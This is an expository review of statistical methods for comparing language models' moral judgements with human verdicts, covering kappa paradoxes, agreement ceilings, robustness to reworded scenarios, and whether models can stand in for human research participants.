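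Kappa is 0 here because chance agreement is 1 × .98 + 0 × .02, or .98, the same as the observed agreement. Whenever one rater gives the same answer throughout, kappa is 0 however often the other rater agrees, unless the other also gives that answer every time, in which case kappa is undefined. High agreement with low kappa is called the *kappa paradox*, which Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described in 1990.

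Four of the checks show when the paradox is a good excuse for a low kappa and when it isn't (the AC1 values are own arithmetic):

| Check | Agreement | "Yes" from each person | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended feature altered | 98% | 100 and 98 | .00 | .98 |
| Text coherent | 96% | 99 and 95 | .32 | .96 |
| Passes overall | 94% | 99 and 95 | −.02 | .94 |
| Unintended changes | 75% | 19 and 8 | −.04 | .67 |

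In both middle rows, one person rejected one text and the other rejected five. The single text was among the five for coherence but not for the overall verdict (own arithmetic). Kappa is .32 for coherence and −.02 for the overall verdict because of that one text, so neither value means much.

In the row on unintended changes, the low kappa reflects real disagreement, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the pattern across their table to the paradox. One person flagged 19 texts and the other flagged eight, but they had only one text in common (own arithmetic). Two people flagging that many texts at random would have agreed about as well. AC1 is still a respectable .67 because both people left most texts unflagged.

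Kappa is high when agreement is high and raters use both answers often. In the same study, two people checked whether models' written reasoning included a reconsideration of the conclusion. They agreed on 94.9 percent of the texts, less than the 98 percent above, but kappa was .90.

### Classifying an answer or judging a dilemma

A human kappa is relevant to moral judgement only if people were making moral judgements. In one condition, van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models a dilemma without asking for a verdict, and the models replied with free-form advice. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini then sorted each reply into one of five categories: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, both are, nobody is, or the reply gives no verdict. Two people did the same for 59 replies:

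| Who classified the replies | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 67.8% | .588 |
| First person and GPT-4.1-mini | 47.5% | .356 |
| Second person and GPT-4.1-mini | 55.9% | .465 |

The average kappa between a person and the model is .411, clearly below the .588 between the two people. (The paper's main text gives a slightly lower human kappa of .57.) But the people and the model were identifying whom each reply blamed, not judging the dilemmas themselves. Someone who thought the narrator blameless still had to choose "narrator at fault" if the reply said so. These kappas therefore measure how reliably people and a model can tell whom a text blames, and .588 should not be used as a ceiling for agreement on moral verdicts.

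Even as a measure of how well the model reads replies, the figure depends on the sample and the categories. The sample deliberately included many ambiguous replies, which lowers agreement. GPT-4.1-mini labelled 40 percent of the replies "no verdict", while the two people gave that label to 15 to 19 percent. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked only whether a reply blamed the narrator, the kappa between the two people rose to .76, and the model's kappa with them was .79 to .90.

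### The best possible score on a divided item

Suppose 70 percent of people would call an act wrong and 30 percent would not. Two random people agree if both say "wrong" or both say "not wrong", which happens with probability

.70² + .30² = .58

If 70 percent of people judge an act wrong, predicting "wrong" for everyone matches a random person's verdict 70 percent of the time. No predictor can do better on average without information about the person, so the item-popularity baseline, which predicts the majority verdict on each item, is then also the ceiling for predicting individual verdicts.

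Many data sets replace the individual verdicts with a majority label. If five people judge the act, at least three of them will say "not wrong" about 16 percent of the time, so the label then records the minority's view. The perfect predictor still says "wrong" and is marked as mistaken. It can match a five-person label at most 84 percent of the time on such items. The ceiling varies a lot with the split (own arithmetic):

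| How people split | Two people agree | Best answer matches one person | Best answer matches a five-person majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 51% | 55% | 59% |
| 70 to 30 | 58% | 70% | 84% |
| 90 to 10 | 82% | 90% | 99% |

Adding raters helps most when one view has a clear majority. With 25 raters, the label matches the minority's view 2 percent of the time on a 70–30 item, but 31 percent of the time on a 55–45 item (own arithmetic).

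As with ratings, the kappa between two people is lower than the ceiling, and the ceiling can again be its square root. If half of the items split 70 to 30 towards "wrong" and the other half 70 to 30 towards "not wrong", chance agreement is .50. Two people then have a kappa of (.58 − .50) / .50 = .16, while the perfect predictor has a kappa of (.70 − .50) / .50 = .40, which is √.16.

Real items differ in how divisive they are, so agreement between people gives only a range for the ceiling. If two people agree on a share a of two-way verdicts, the best possible match with one person lies between

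a and [1 + √(2a − 1)] / 2

The upper limit applies when all items are equally divisive, and the lower limit when people are unanimous about some items and split evenly on the rest.

*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports agreement among three people who decided which action was preferable in 100 everyday dilemmas. On one of two sets of decisions, pairs of them agreed on 65 to 68 percent of the dilemmas, with kappas of .30 to .36. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the low agreement, because the same three people agreed almost perfectly about what would benefit the person described (a multi-rater kappa of .92). With agreement of about 66 percent, the highest rate at which a model could match one of these people is between 66 and 78 percent, and the highest possible kappa is between about .32 and .57 (own arithmetic).

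Russo and colleagues recorded the size of the majority for each of their forum dilemmas, from an even split to unanimity. If the majorities were spread evenly over that range, two random commenters would agree about 67 percent of the time, and a model that always gave the majority verdict would agree with a random commenter 75 percent of the time (own arithmetic). A model with 70 percent agreement would then agree with commenters more often than commenters agree with one another, but would still be below the 75 percent ceiling.

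### The ceiling estimate for Scruples

These calculations require the true split on each item, but researchers see only a few people's verdicts. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) developed a way to address this problem in *Scruples*. Their data set contains 32,766 anecdotes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", which Russo and colleagues also used, and 626,714 verdicts from commenters. The five possible verdicts are that the author is in the wrong, the other party is, everybody is, nobody is, or more information is needed.

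In one anecdote, the author closed the door on a salesperson before he could speak, and all seven commenters with recorded verdicts blamed the salesperson. The whole community might not be unanimous. If 85 percent of it sided with the author, seven commenters would still all do so about a third of the time (own arithmetic). Half of the anecdotes have eight verdicts or fewer, so treating the observed shares as the true ones would overstate agreement and set the ceiling too high.

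The method of Lourie and colleagues has four steps:

1. Assume that each anecdote has true shares for the five verdicts, and that these shares follow a Dirichlet distribution, a flexible family of distributions for shares that add up to 1. Estimate from all anecdotes together how often people are united or divided.
2. For each anecdote, combine this general pattern with the verdicts it received. The result is a range of plausible true shares. For the salesperson, they would favour the author strongly but not unanimously.
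3. Draw one set of shares from that range, treat it as the prediction of an "oracle" that knows the community's opinion, and score it against the verdicts actually given.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and average the scores.

Lourie and colleagues call the average the BEST performance, short for Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus. In simulations where they knew the right answer, the estimate was off by 0.1 to 3.1 percent.

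They also asked which of two actions is less ethical, such as telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library or putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The table gives the scores on both tasks as *macro F1*. For each verdict, this measure combines the share of its cases that a predictor found with the share of its uses that were right, and then averages the verdicts with equal weight:

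| Predictor | Anecdotes | Pairs of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest label every time | .161 | .342 |
| Best language model tested | .305 | .783 |
| Human score | .490 | .804 |
| Estimated ceiling | .707 | .846 |

On the anecdotes, the oracle ceiling is far above the human score. Lourie and colleagues call human performance "misleadingly low" on ambiguous tasks, because individuals give their own view while the oracle draws on everyone's. The model was 62 percent of the way to the human score but only 43 percent of the way to the ceiling (own arithmetic), so treating the human score as the ceiling would overstate its progress. The models were versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which are many generations old, so the ceiling is now more useful than their scores.

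Macro F1 also makes the fixed answer look worse than raw agreement does. Always answering "the other party is wrong" scores a macro F1 of .164 on the development data, though it matches the label for about 69 percent of the anecdotes (own arithmetic from that score).

For predictions of the whole distribution, Lourie and colleagues use *cross-entropy*, which penalises a predictor for giving low probability to the verdicts people chose, so lower scores are better. On the development data, their best model scores 1.03 and the estimated ceiling is 0.74. They list 1.61 for the label-only baseline, but that is the score for giving all five verdicts equal probability. Predicting the overall verdict frequencies for every anecdote should score about 1.13. The model covers about a quarter of the distance from 1.13 to the ceiling, compared with two thirds of the distance from 1.61 (own arithmetic).

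The estimate assumes that commenters judge independently. They can see earlier comments, although these appear below the reply box. If commenters copy one another, threads show more agreement than exists in the community, and the ceiling is too high for a predictor that knows only the community's independent opinion. For the pairs of actions, Lourie and colleagues recruited paid workers and selected them partly on how well they agreed with others. This may keep out careless workers, but it can also exclude people with unusual views and so raise the ceiling.

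### Published scores beside the commonest answer

Even the best model in a study can match human verdicts less often than a fixed answer would. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took 62 moral stories from psychology papers and asked 25 people per story whether the act was permissible. They labelled a story "yes" if more than 60 percent said yes, "no" if fewer than 40 percent did, and "ambiguous" otherwise. GPT-4 matched the label on 41.9 percent of the stories, more than any other model. Always answering "ambiguous" would match 46.8 percent (own arithmetic), because 29 of the 62 stories have that label.

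GPT-4 still did better than chance when Nie and colleagues left out the ambiguous stories and compared one "yes" story with one "no" story at a time. It put them in the right order 74 percent of the time, while a fixed answer would score 50 percent. The labels are also noisy. With 25 respondents, a story that divides the population evenly would be labelled "yes" or "no" rather than ambiguous 23 percent of the time (own arithmetic).

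Studies of the Reddit forum show how much the majority-answer rate can vary even when all the dilemmas come from one place:

| Study | Human verdict | Commonest verdict | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sachdeva and van Nuenen | Comment with the highest score | Not the asshole | 76.4% |
| Lourie and colleagues | Most frequent verdict in the comments | Other party is wrong | about 69% (own arithmetic) |
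| Li and colleagues | Community's verdict, after filtering the posts | Asshole | 53.6% |

Compared with always giving the same answer, a model that scored 70 percent would do worse on the first data set, about equally well on *Scruples*, and much better on the third.

The first row comes from *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), which compared seven models' verdicts with the forum's on 10,826 posts. GPT-4 agreed best, with an alpha of .34, followed by PaLM 2 Bison with .21. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B agreed least, with alphas of −.29 and −.52. Llama 2 7B blamed the author in 79 percent of the posts.

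These alphas are hard to interpret. Given how often Mistral and the forum used each verdict, alpha for unordered verdicts can't fall below about −.38, even if the two never agree (own arithmetic). Perhaps the calculation treated the five verdicts as numbers on a scale, which would make some disagreements count more than others for no moral reason. Either way, readers can't convert .34 into a percentage of matching verdicts, so they can't tell whether GPT-4 beat the 76.4 percent achievable by always giving the same verdict.

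Sachdeva and van Nuenen also don't report how well commenters agree with one another, although they collected about 44 comments with verdicts for each post. An alpha of .34 would be poor if two commenters typically reached .60, but quite good if they reached .30.

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, tested 13 newer models on 847 posts. On average, the models blamed the author in 39.6 percent of the posts, while the forum blamed the author in 53.6 percent, and 12 of the 13 models were more lenient than the forum. This is good evidence of leniency but little evidence of how well the models agree with the forum on particular posts, because a model could blame authors as often as the forum does but in the wrong posts. The gap between the rates does mean that a model with the average rate can match at most 86 percent of the forum's verdicts, and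 that its kappa can't exceed .72 (own arithmetic).

Few studies seem to report the majority-answer rate, the model's score and the agreement among people on the same dilemmas, even though anyone with the individual verdicts can calculate all three.

### What to report when verdicts are unequal

The most useful thing to publish is a table of counts for each pair of human and model verdicts. Readers can calculate every coefficient from it, including ones the researchers didn't think of. In the invented example at the start of this section, the table would show that one predictor never predicts "wrong".

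Studies should report raw agreement alongside the majority-answer rate and the share of cases the model got right for each verdict. The invented model got 60 percent of the wrong acts and 93 percent of the acceptable ones right, compared with 0 and 100 percent for always answering "acceptable". Kappa is a good single summary if the study also gives the kappa between people on the same items, an estimate of the ceiling, and the number of people whose judgements produced each label. A study that uses alpha should name the version.

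Kappas from data sets with different mixtures of verdicts aren't comparable. If the invented model still called the same shares of wrong and acceptable acts "wrong", its kappa would be .53 on a set where half the acts are wrong and .22 where only 2 percent are (own arithmetic). Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by using equal numbers of each verdict, so that always giving the same answer scores only 50 percent. But balancing the set also makes false alarms look rarer. One in ten of the model's "wrong" verdicts would be mistaken on the balanced set, compared with half on the original 100 acts.

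When nearly all answers are the same, as in the checks of rewritten dilemmas, the counts are more informative than any coefficient. "One person rejected no texts and the other rejected two" is clearer than a kappa of 0.00 or an AC1 of 0.98. If the rare verdict is the one that matters, the study needs more cases of it, because a thousand more acceptable acts would show almost nothing about how often a model recognises a wrong act.

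## Whether agreement survives changes to the scenario

A model can score highly on a fixed set of scenarios without reading them closely. A stricter test alters a scenario so that people judge it differently, and checks whether the model's judgement changes too. In one of Schröder and colleagues' 30 scenarios, someone cuts off a local elder's beard to shame him. Changing one letter, so that "shame" becomes "shave", raises people's average rating from −2.94 to 0.48. GPT-4o-mini's rating rises only from −3.90 to −3.82, which is almost as low as its rating for executing surrendering troops.

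The reverse control changes the wording but keeps the meaning, so the judgement should stay the same. The two controls detect opposite faults. A model that is insensitive to small edits would do very well on the reverse control and badly on the first, so stable judgements under paraphrase are not evidence that a model responds to changes in meaning.

### One changed word in 30 scenarios

Schröder and colleagues wrote an altered version of each scenario, usually by replacing a word or two. Each of the 374 participants rated only the originals or only the reworded items, and the instructions warned people and models alike that some behaviours might seem bizarre and that these were not errors. Some of the changes were:

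| Change to the scenario | People's mean, before and after | GPT-4o-mini's mean, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigned to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
| Took a shortcut / ran on the course to win a marathon | −2.51 / 1.22 | −3.80 / −3.90 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |
| Shielded their partner / money from falling debris | 3.12 / 0.00 | 4.00 / 3.85 |
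| Drove an hour / a second out of their way for a friend | 3.14 / 3.01 | 3.78 / 3.76 |

Over all 30 pairs, agreement with people fell sharply for every model:

| | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, reworded items | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | .97 | .46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .99 | .53 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 70b | .99 | .64 | 1.18 |
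| CENTAUR | .99 | .61 | 1.25 |

GPT-3.5's correlation with people on the reworded items appears to be .46. The paper's significance test for the fall in correlation uses this value, and the test's published result fits .46 better than the .51 in the paper's table of correlations (own arithmetic). The .51 appears to compare people's ratings of the reworded items with GPT-3.5's ratings of the *original* ones.

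The best baseline for these correlations is people's ratings of the original items, which ignore the rewording. They correlate .54 with people's ratings of the reworded items. GPT-4o-mini's correlation was .53, so it did no better than this baseline. Llama and CENTAUR did slightly better, but with only 30 items the difference could easily be due to chance.

CENTAUR's extra training on psychology experiments brought no visible gain over Llama. Both models changed their ratings more than the two OpenAI models did, but their changes differed from people's. Schröder and colleagues fitted lines to predict the new ratings from the old. For both models, separate lines for the model and for people fitted significantly better than one shared line.

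The direction of the changes is a poor test of agreement on these items. In the 24 pairs counted here, people always rated the new version of a good act lower and the new version of a bad act higher, so a rule that moves every rating towards the middle would get every direction right. GPT-4o-mini's ratings moved the same way as people's in 19 of the 24 pairs, mostly by tiny amounts (own arithmetic). Such a rule would no longer always succeed if some edits made good acts better and others made bad acts worse.

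### Noise and a narrower spread

People disagreed more about the reworded items, so noise is an obvious suspect. Their means have a variance of about 1.7, compared with 8.3 for the originals, and the squared standard deviations average about 5.1. (These figures, and the others calculated from individual reworded ratings in this section, are own arithmetic on 25 of the 30 items.) With about 187 raters per item, the variance formula gives

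Rₖ = (1.69 − 5.07/187) / 1.69 = .984, and a noise ceiling of √.984 = .99

Noise could have pulled a correlation of .99 down to .53 only if roughly one person had rated each item.

The narrower spread lowers the correlation, but by far too little to explain the observed figures. If GPT-4o-mini's errors around the best straight line had stayed the same size as on the original items, its correlation would have fallen from .99 to about .95. For GPT-3.5, the same calculation gives about .84. GPT-4o-mini's mean absolute error, which doesn't depend on the spread, also tripled, from 0.89 to 2.7 scale points.

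On the reworded items, one person's ratings should correlate about .49 with the average of the others. GPT-4o-mini's correlation of .53 makes it equivalent to about one person, down from about 19 on the original items. The model is arguably still as good as a typical participant, but averaging more of its answers wouldn't help, since it gave nearly the same wrong answer in all ten runs.

### Were the new sentences too strange?

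The main reply is *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) by Dillion, Liu and colleagues, whose group produced the 2023 result. They object that many of the reworded sentences make little sense, such as one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten and another about closing the elevator door on an elderly mosquito. When they asked people how confusing each scenario was, the reworded items received an average confusion rating of 2.70, compared with 1.45 for the originals.

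They also ran four models on both versions. The models' errors were on average 1.08 scale points larger on the reworded items. Adjusting for how confusing people found each item reduced the gap to 0.63. Also adjusting for how much people disagreed reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant. Dillion and colleagues infer that confusing items and unstable human judgements probably caused much of the models' failure.

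The adjusted gap is weak support for that. Its 95 percent interval runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with no gap and also with one as large as before the adjustment. Adjusting for disagreement is also questionable, because it may remove part of the change that the models failed to follow. Ratings can vary more when their mean is near the middle of the scale, so disagreement tends to grow when an edit moves an item towards the middle. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that disagreement reflects real controversy as well as sampling noise.

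GPT-4o-mini's largest errors, of more than five points each, were on two clear sentences, one about campaigning for rightfully convicted prisoners and the other about running a marathon course in order to win. Its errors on the silliest sentences were smaller and close to its average. It missed by 2.8 points on rescuing a tree from a kitten, 2.5 on offering to paint a neighbour's dog, and 2.5 on lashing a pony with a blade of grass.

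Strange sentences raise a problem that doesn't show up in the noise ceiling. If half of the raters think "helped a man in a wheelchair into a busy intersection" describes help and half think it describes attempted murder, the mean will be nearly the same with new raters, but that mean averages judgements of two different acts. The AI company Imbue also found high error rates among human raters on reworded ethical scenarios, partly because the raters misread them. The prisoners item has the largest standard deviation of the reworded items in this calculation, 2.93, perhaps because some people read "rightfully" as the more familiar "wrongfully". If so, careful readers would have changed their ratings even more than the published averages suggest, and GPT-4o-mini's failure would look worse.

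### Clearer scenarios and newer models

Dillion and colleagues also made their own test by taking 72 scenarios from the 2023 set and changing how much help or harm each act caused, how vulnerable the person affected was, or whether the act was intentional. A sample of 727 Americans, matched to the population by age, gender and ethnicity, rated the scenarios. Ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and the open model Qwen-3-32B correlated with the human ratings at .97 to .98 on the original scenarios and .89 to .95 on the new ones. The models' errors were 0.08 points larger on the new scenarios, a difference well within chance.

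This is much better than .46 to .64, and two of the models are ones that did badly in the earlier experiment, so the choice of edits matters a great deal. How strongly the result is evidence that models follow a change depends on how much the edits changed people's ratings. If people's ratings of the old versions correlate .90 with their ratings of the new ones, a model that ignored every edit would also score about .90. If the correlation is nearer .54, a score of .95 is strong evidence that the model responded to the edits. The study has the ratings needed to calculate this correlation.

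The models also rank differently by correlation than by error. GPT-5 had the highest overall correlation, 0.97, but its mean squared error was 1.00, compared with 0.57 for Qwen-3-32B.

Newer models probably follow changes of meaning better. In Imbue's original test, GPT-3 labelled straightforward scenarios correctly but failed on reworded ones, and larger models up to GPT-3 were more certain of their wrong answers. GPT-4 later got most of the same scenarios right. The newest model in the study by Dillion and colleagues is GPT-5, released in August 2025. The gap of 1.08 points pools all four models, so it doesn't show how GPT-5 alone handled the sentences of Schröder and colleagues. No one seems to have repeated that experiment in published work with a model released in 2026.

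Schröder and colleagues included rated examples in every prompt. Examples of clearly good and clearly bad acts could encourage a model to sort new sentences into the same two groups, but the experiment can't show whether they did, because it had no prompts without examples.

### When context should change a judgement

Small changes in circumstances can also shift people's judgements without turning a good act into a bad one. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, took 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They used GPT-4o to write up to three variations of each dilemma, all with the same physical outcome. One spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, one described the victims' suffering vividly, and one replaced a stranger with someone close ("hostages" became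 "your family").

Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, a close relationship raised support for breaking the rule by 12 points, vivid suffering by 11 and explicit benefits by 8. Explicit benefits, which moved people least, had the largest effect on most models.

Because almost every shift goes the same way, a model could match the average shift just by leaning towards rule-breaking whenever the text gets longer. Sauter and Schirmer therefore also measured whether models and people shifted on the same dilemmas. The table compares this with agreement on the unaltered dilemmas, which they scored in three classes (break the rule, keep it, or ambiguous), for the best-aligned model from each provider:

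| Model | Agreement before any change | Shift correlation, benefits | Shift correlation, suffering | Shift correlation, relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | .65 | .40 | .50 | .28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | .60 | .34 | .41 | .32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | .50 | .40 | .20 | .09 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | .45 | .17 | −.12 | .43 |
| Qwen3-8B | .45 | .24 | .37 | .39 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B | .35 | .52 | .61 | .18 |

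OpenHermes agrees least with people on the unaltered dilemmas, but for two of the three kinds of added context, its judgements shift most like theirs. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that agreement on the unaltered dilemmas is largely separate from agreement on how context changes judgements.

Agreement before a change and correlation with the human shifts are different measures, but 20 dilemmas are too few to show how closely they are related. Only three of the 18 shift correlations differ from zero at the usual significance level. The human shifts are noisy as well. If the survey divided people evenly among the four versions, each version got about 33 answers, and one dilemma's shift has a standard error of up to 12 points, as large as the average shift. The evidence that the two measures are separate also depends heavily on one small model, OpenHermes. Across the six models, agreement before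 the change has almost no correlation with the average shift correlation (.07), but without OpenHermes it would be about .7 (all own calculations).

### When only the wording changes

For the reverse control, van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 dilemmas that people had posted on the Reddit forum in early 2025. They had a model make surface edits (such as removing a sentence or changing the weather), retell the story from another point of view without the forum's jargon, or add a persuasive remark. Four other models judged every version. The table shows how often a verdict differed from the model's usual verdict on the original, beside how often the model disagreed with itself over three runs of the same text:

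| Model | Disagreed with itself | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasive remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All models | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the effect of surface edits as largely noise because the edits change 7.5 percent of verdicts, while repeated runs disagree on 8.3 percent of dilemmas. This comparison makes the models look too stable. The 8.3 percent counts a dilemma if any of three runs differs, whereas the 7.5 percent compares one new verdict with the most common of three. For a model that wavers between two verdicts, the first kind of disagreement is 1.5 to 3 times as frequent as the second. The comparable noise level is therefore about 3 to 5.5 percent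 (own arithmetic), so surface edits do seem to change a few verdicts.

Changing the point of view matters far more. Retelling in the third person changed 27.3 percent of verdicts, and retelling in the first person changed 21.3 percent. The main effect was more verdicts that everybody or nobody was at fault. Across all edits to the text, 58 percent of the verdict changes altered whether the narrator was to blame at all. One possible explanation, which the study doesn't test, is that a model associates the forum's jargon with how such threads usually end.

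Persuasive remarks are a less clear case because they can add evidence. In one dilemma, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, given her anxiety. When his closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. The models may be oversensitive to phrasing, or they may be reacting fairly to someone who sounds sure of himself. The study compares the models' verdicts on the edited texts with their own earlier verdicts, not with human verdicts on the same edited texts. Two people checked 100 of the edited dilemmas and found that every one kept the central conflict, but people might still judge an edited version differently from the original.

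Changing the instructions had effects as large as retelling the dilemmas. On the unaltered dilemmas, asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 percent of verdicts. When the models were given only the dilemma and not asked for a verdict, the classified outcome differed in 55 percent of cases, and the share blaming the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 percent. Changes to the instructions still altered 19.4 percent of verdicts from models that reason at length before answering.

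Even the question is hard to reword without changing its meaning. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) replaced "Should I...?" with "Is it morally permissible...?" in the trolley problem, where diverting a runaway tram kills one person and saves five. With the new question, all four OpenAI models tended towards approving the diversion. GPT-4o had seemed more reluctant in an earlier study, but Himmelreich attributes this to safety refusals triggered by the request for advice. The two questions also differ in meaning because an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. So a change in a model's answer is a fault only if people would answer both questions the same way.

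Recent models' ratings are stable under some of these changes. Grammatical errors left moral ratings unchanged, and Cho and colleagues likewise found no detectable effect of economic value on the moral ratings of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), whose models include GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, reports a test in which a random fifth of its dilemmas each had two rewordings. Each model placed the dilemmas in much the same order across wordings, with rank correlations of at least .87, but its most common answer was identical under all three wordings in only 50 to 75 percent of the dilemmas. Paraphrasing a scenario could therefore still change the exact rating a model gives.

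### What memorised test items would explain

A model may have memorised the published ratings or only the published sentences, with different effects. Memorised ratings would explain a correlation of .99 on the original items, but GPT-4o-mini shows little sign of them, since a model reproducing the published means would have followed the human order among the good acts. This doesn't rule out memorised ratings in GPT-3.5 or any other model, whose ratings need the same check.

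A model might respond to an edited scenario as if it were unchanged because it memorised the original sentences. It might, for example, answer the scenario about the elder according to the version in its training data. However, patterns in ordinary language could cause the same error. Campaigns for wrongfully convicted prisoners are common in news and fiction, and campaigns for rightfully convicted ones are rare, so a model could misjudge the sentence without having seen the test.

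Memory of the test items can't fully explain the high correlations, since the models in the study by Dillion and colleagues reached correlations of .89 to .95 on scenarios they are unlikely to have seen. A model might reach much of that agreement just by telling good acts from bad, which doesn't require having seen the items.

Researchers could test whether memory of the test items causes the failures by writing new pairs of scenarios and keeping both versions unpublished. If it does, models should respond correctly to edits to the new scenarios more often than to equally large edits to published ones. If they miss both kinds of edit equally often, the problem is in how they process the text, and keeping the test items secret won't solve it.

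## Whether a language model can replace human participants

The case for using a language model in place of people usually takes this form:

1. A model's ratings of moral scenarios correlate very highly with people's mean ratings.
2. So the model reproduces human moral judgement.
3. So researchers can use its answers as data about people.

The correlation of .95 for GPT-3.5 supports the premise, but a model can reach a correlation that high without ranking good acts as people do, reflecting people's disagreements, or responding to a changed word. Even if a model predicted the mean rating of every scenario perfectly, whether its answers could replace people's would depend on what the researchers wanted to find out.

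### Drafting items, predicting results and replacing a sample

Although their title raises the possibility of replacing human participants, Dillion and colleagues mainly defend more modest uses of language models. Researchers could try out dozens of half-formed ideas on a model, check whether new questions work as expected, and compare the model's answers with human data they have already collected. A model doesn't get tired during long surveys, but it is poorly suited to studying behaviour such as littering. Dillion and colleagues recommend that researchers change their prior beliefs only a little in response to data from a model.

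Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023) reply in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* that these uses replace hardly any participants. Generating hypotheses never required participants, and a model can corroborate human data only if somebody has collected the data. Pilot studies do use participants, but partly to find out whether people misunderstand a question, and a model that reads very well is a poor guide to whether people will. If people misread "rightfully convicted" as "wrongfully convicted" in the reworded scenarios, a pilot study with people could have revealed it.

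A high correlation across scenarios helps with some of this work. A psychologist who needs 20 clearly immoral acts can ask a model to pick candidates from a long list, then have people rate those 20 to catch any bad picks.

Predicting the result of an experiment is more ambitious. A researcher with ideas for ten studies and money for one could simulate all ten and run the most promising one with people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call this "simulate-then-validate". In "validate-then-simulate", researchers show that a model matched people in one setting and then rely on the model alone in a related one. Only this second approach replaces human participants, and it collects no later human answers that could expose a mistake.

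### Why a correlation across scenarios is poor evidence about experiments

Most psychology experiments test whether a judgement changes when something else does. One might test whether people judge wrongdoing less harshly after reading about the wrongdoer's difficult childhood.

Imagine that two groups of people rate the same scenarios, and that an extra sentence raises every mean rating in one group by Δ = 0.3 points on the scale from −4 to +4. A model predicts the ratings without the sentence perfectly but doesn't react to the sentence at all. Within each group, its ratings correlate 1 with people's, because adding a constant doesn't change a correlation. With both groups' means in one calculation, and T for the variance between scenarios, the correlation is

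r = √[T / (T + Δ²/4)]

For the 30 scenarios of Schröder and colleagues, T is 8.3, so a model that did not respond to the extra sentence would correlate √(8.3 / 8.3225), or .999, with the human ratings, even though it missed the only effect the experiment tested. A model that predicted an effect of the right size in the wrong direction would still correlate .995. The extra sentence would have to move ratings by 1.9 points before the unresponsive model's correlation fell to .95 (all own calculations).

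For an experiment, what matters is whether the model's errors differ between the conditions. If ē is the model's average error in a condition, then

model's effect − human effect = ē(treatment) − ē(control)

A model's accuracy on individual answers doesn't determine how accurately it estimates an effect, because the effect is a difference between conditions. If a model rated every act two points too harshly in both conditions, the errors would cancel and the estimated effect would be exactly right. Tiny errors could make the estimate badly wrong if they were positive in one condition and negative in the other.

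The same problem arises in regressions and comparisons between groups. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled cases with 90 percent accuracy. A regression on its labels was off by about 30 percent, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used the same simulated answers to measure how accurately language models predict individual answers and the effects of interventions. The human data came from an experiment that tested 11 interventions on climate beliefs and behaviour with 59,508 people from 62 countries. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku each simulated the participants from their profiles. On a 100-point scale, the language models' predictions of individual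 answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, compared with 23 to 24 for two simple regression models fitted to human data. The language models' estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions. Across countries, errors in the answers and errors in the effects had a rank correlation of only .10.

Choosing the prompt that produced the most realistic answers usually made the estimated effects of interventions less accurate. Li and Ji compared prompts by how closely the model's answers matched those of people who had received no intervention, as a researcher would have to do before running the experiment. The prompt with the smallest errors gave the model answers from similar respondents as examples. Compared with the basic prompt, it increased the error in the estimated effects for eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome.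 For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of pro-environmental action, this error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

The models erred partly by linking action too closely to belief. In the experiment, people's belief in climate change correlated .11 with their actions, while GPT-4o-mini's simulated beliefs and actions correlated .39. A similar error could matter in moral psychology, where people often fail to do what they say is right. These models are small, though, and larger ones may make smaller errors.

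### Replications with models from 2022 and 2023

Text-davinci-003, the model behind the .95 correlation, did poorly on whole experiments in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2023). Park, Schoenegger and Zhu took 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, and ran each about 1,000 times. They couldn't analyse six of the studies because nearly all runs gave the same answer to a key question. One of the six was the trolley problem, on which people disagree.

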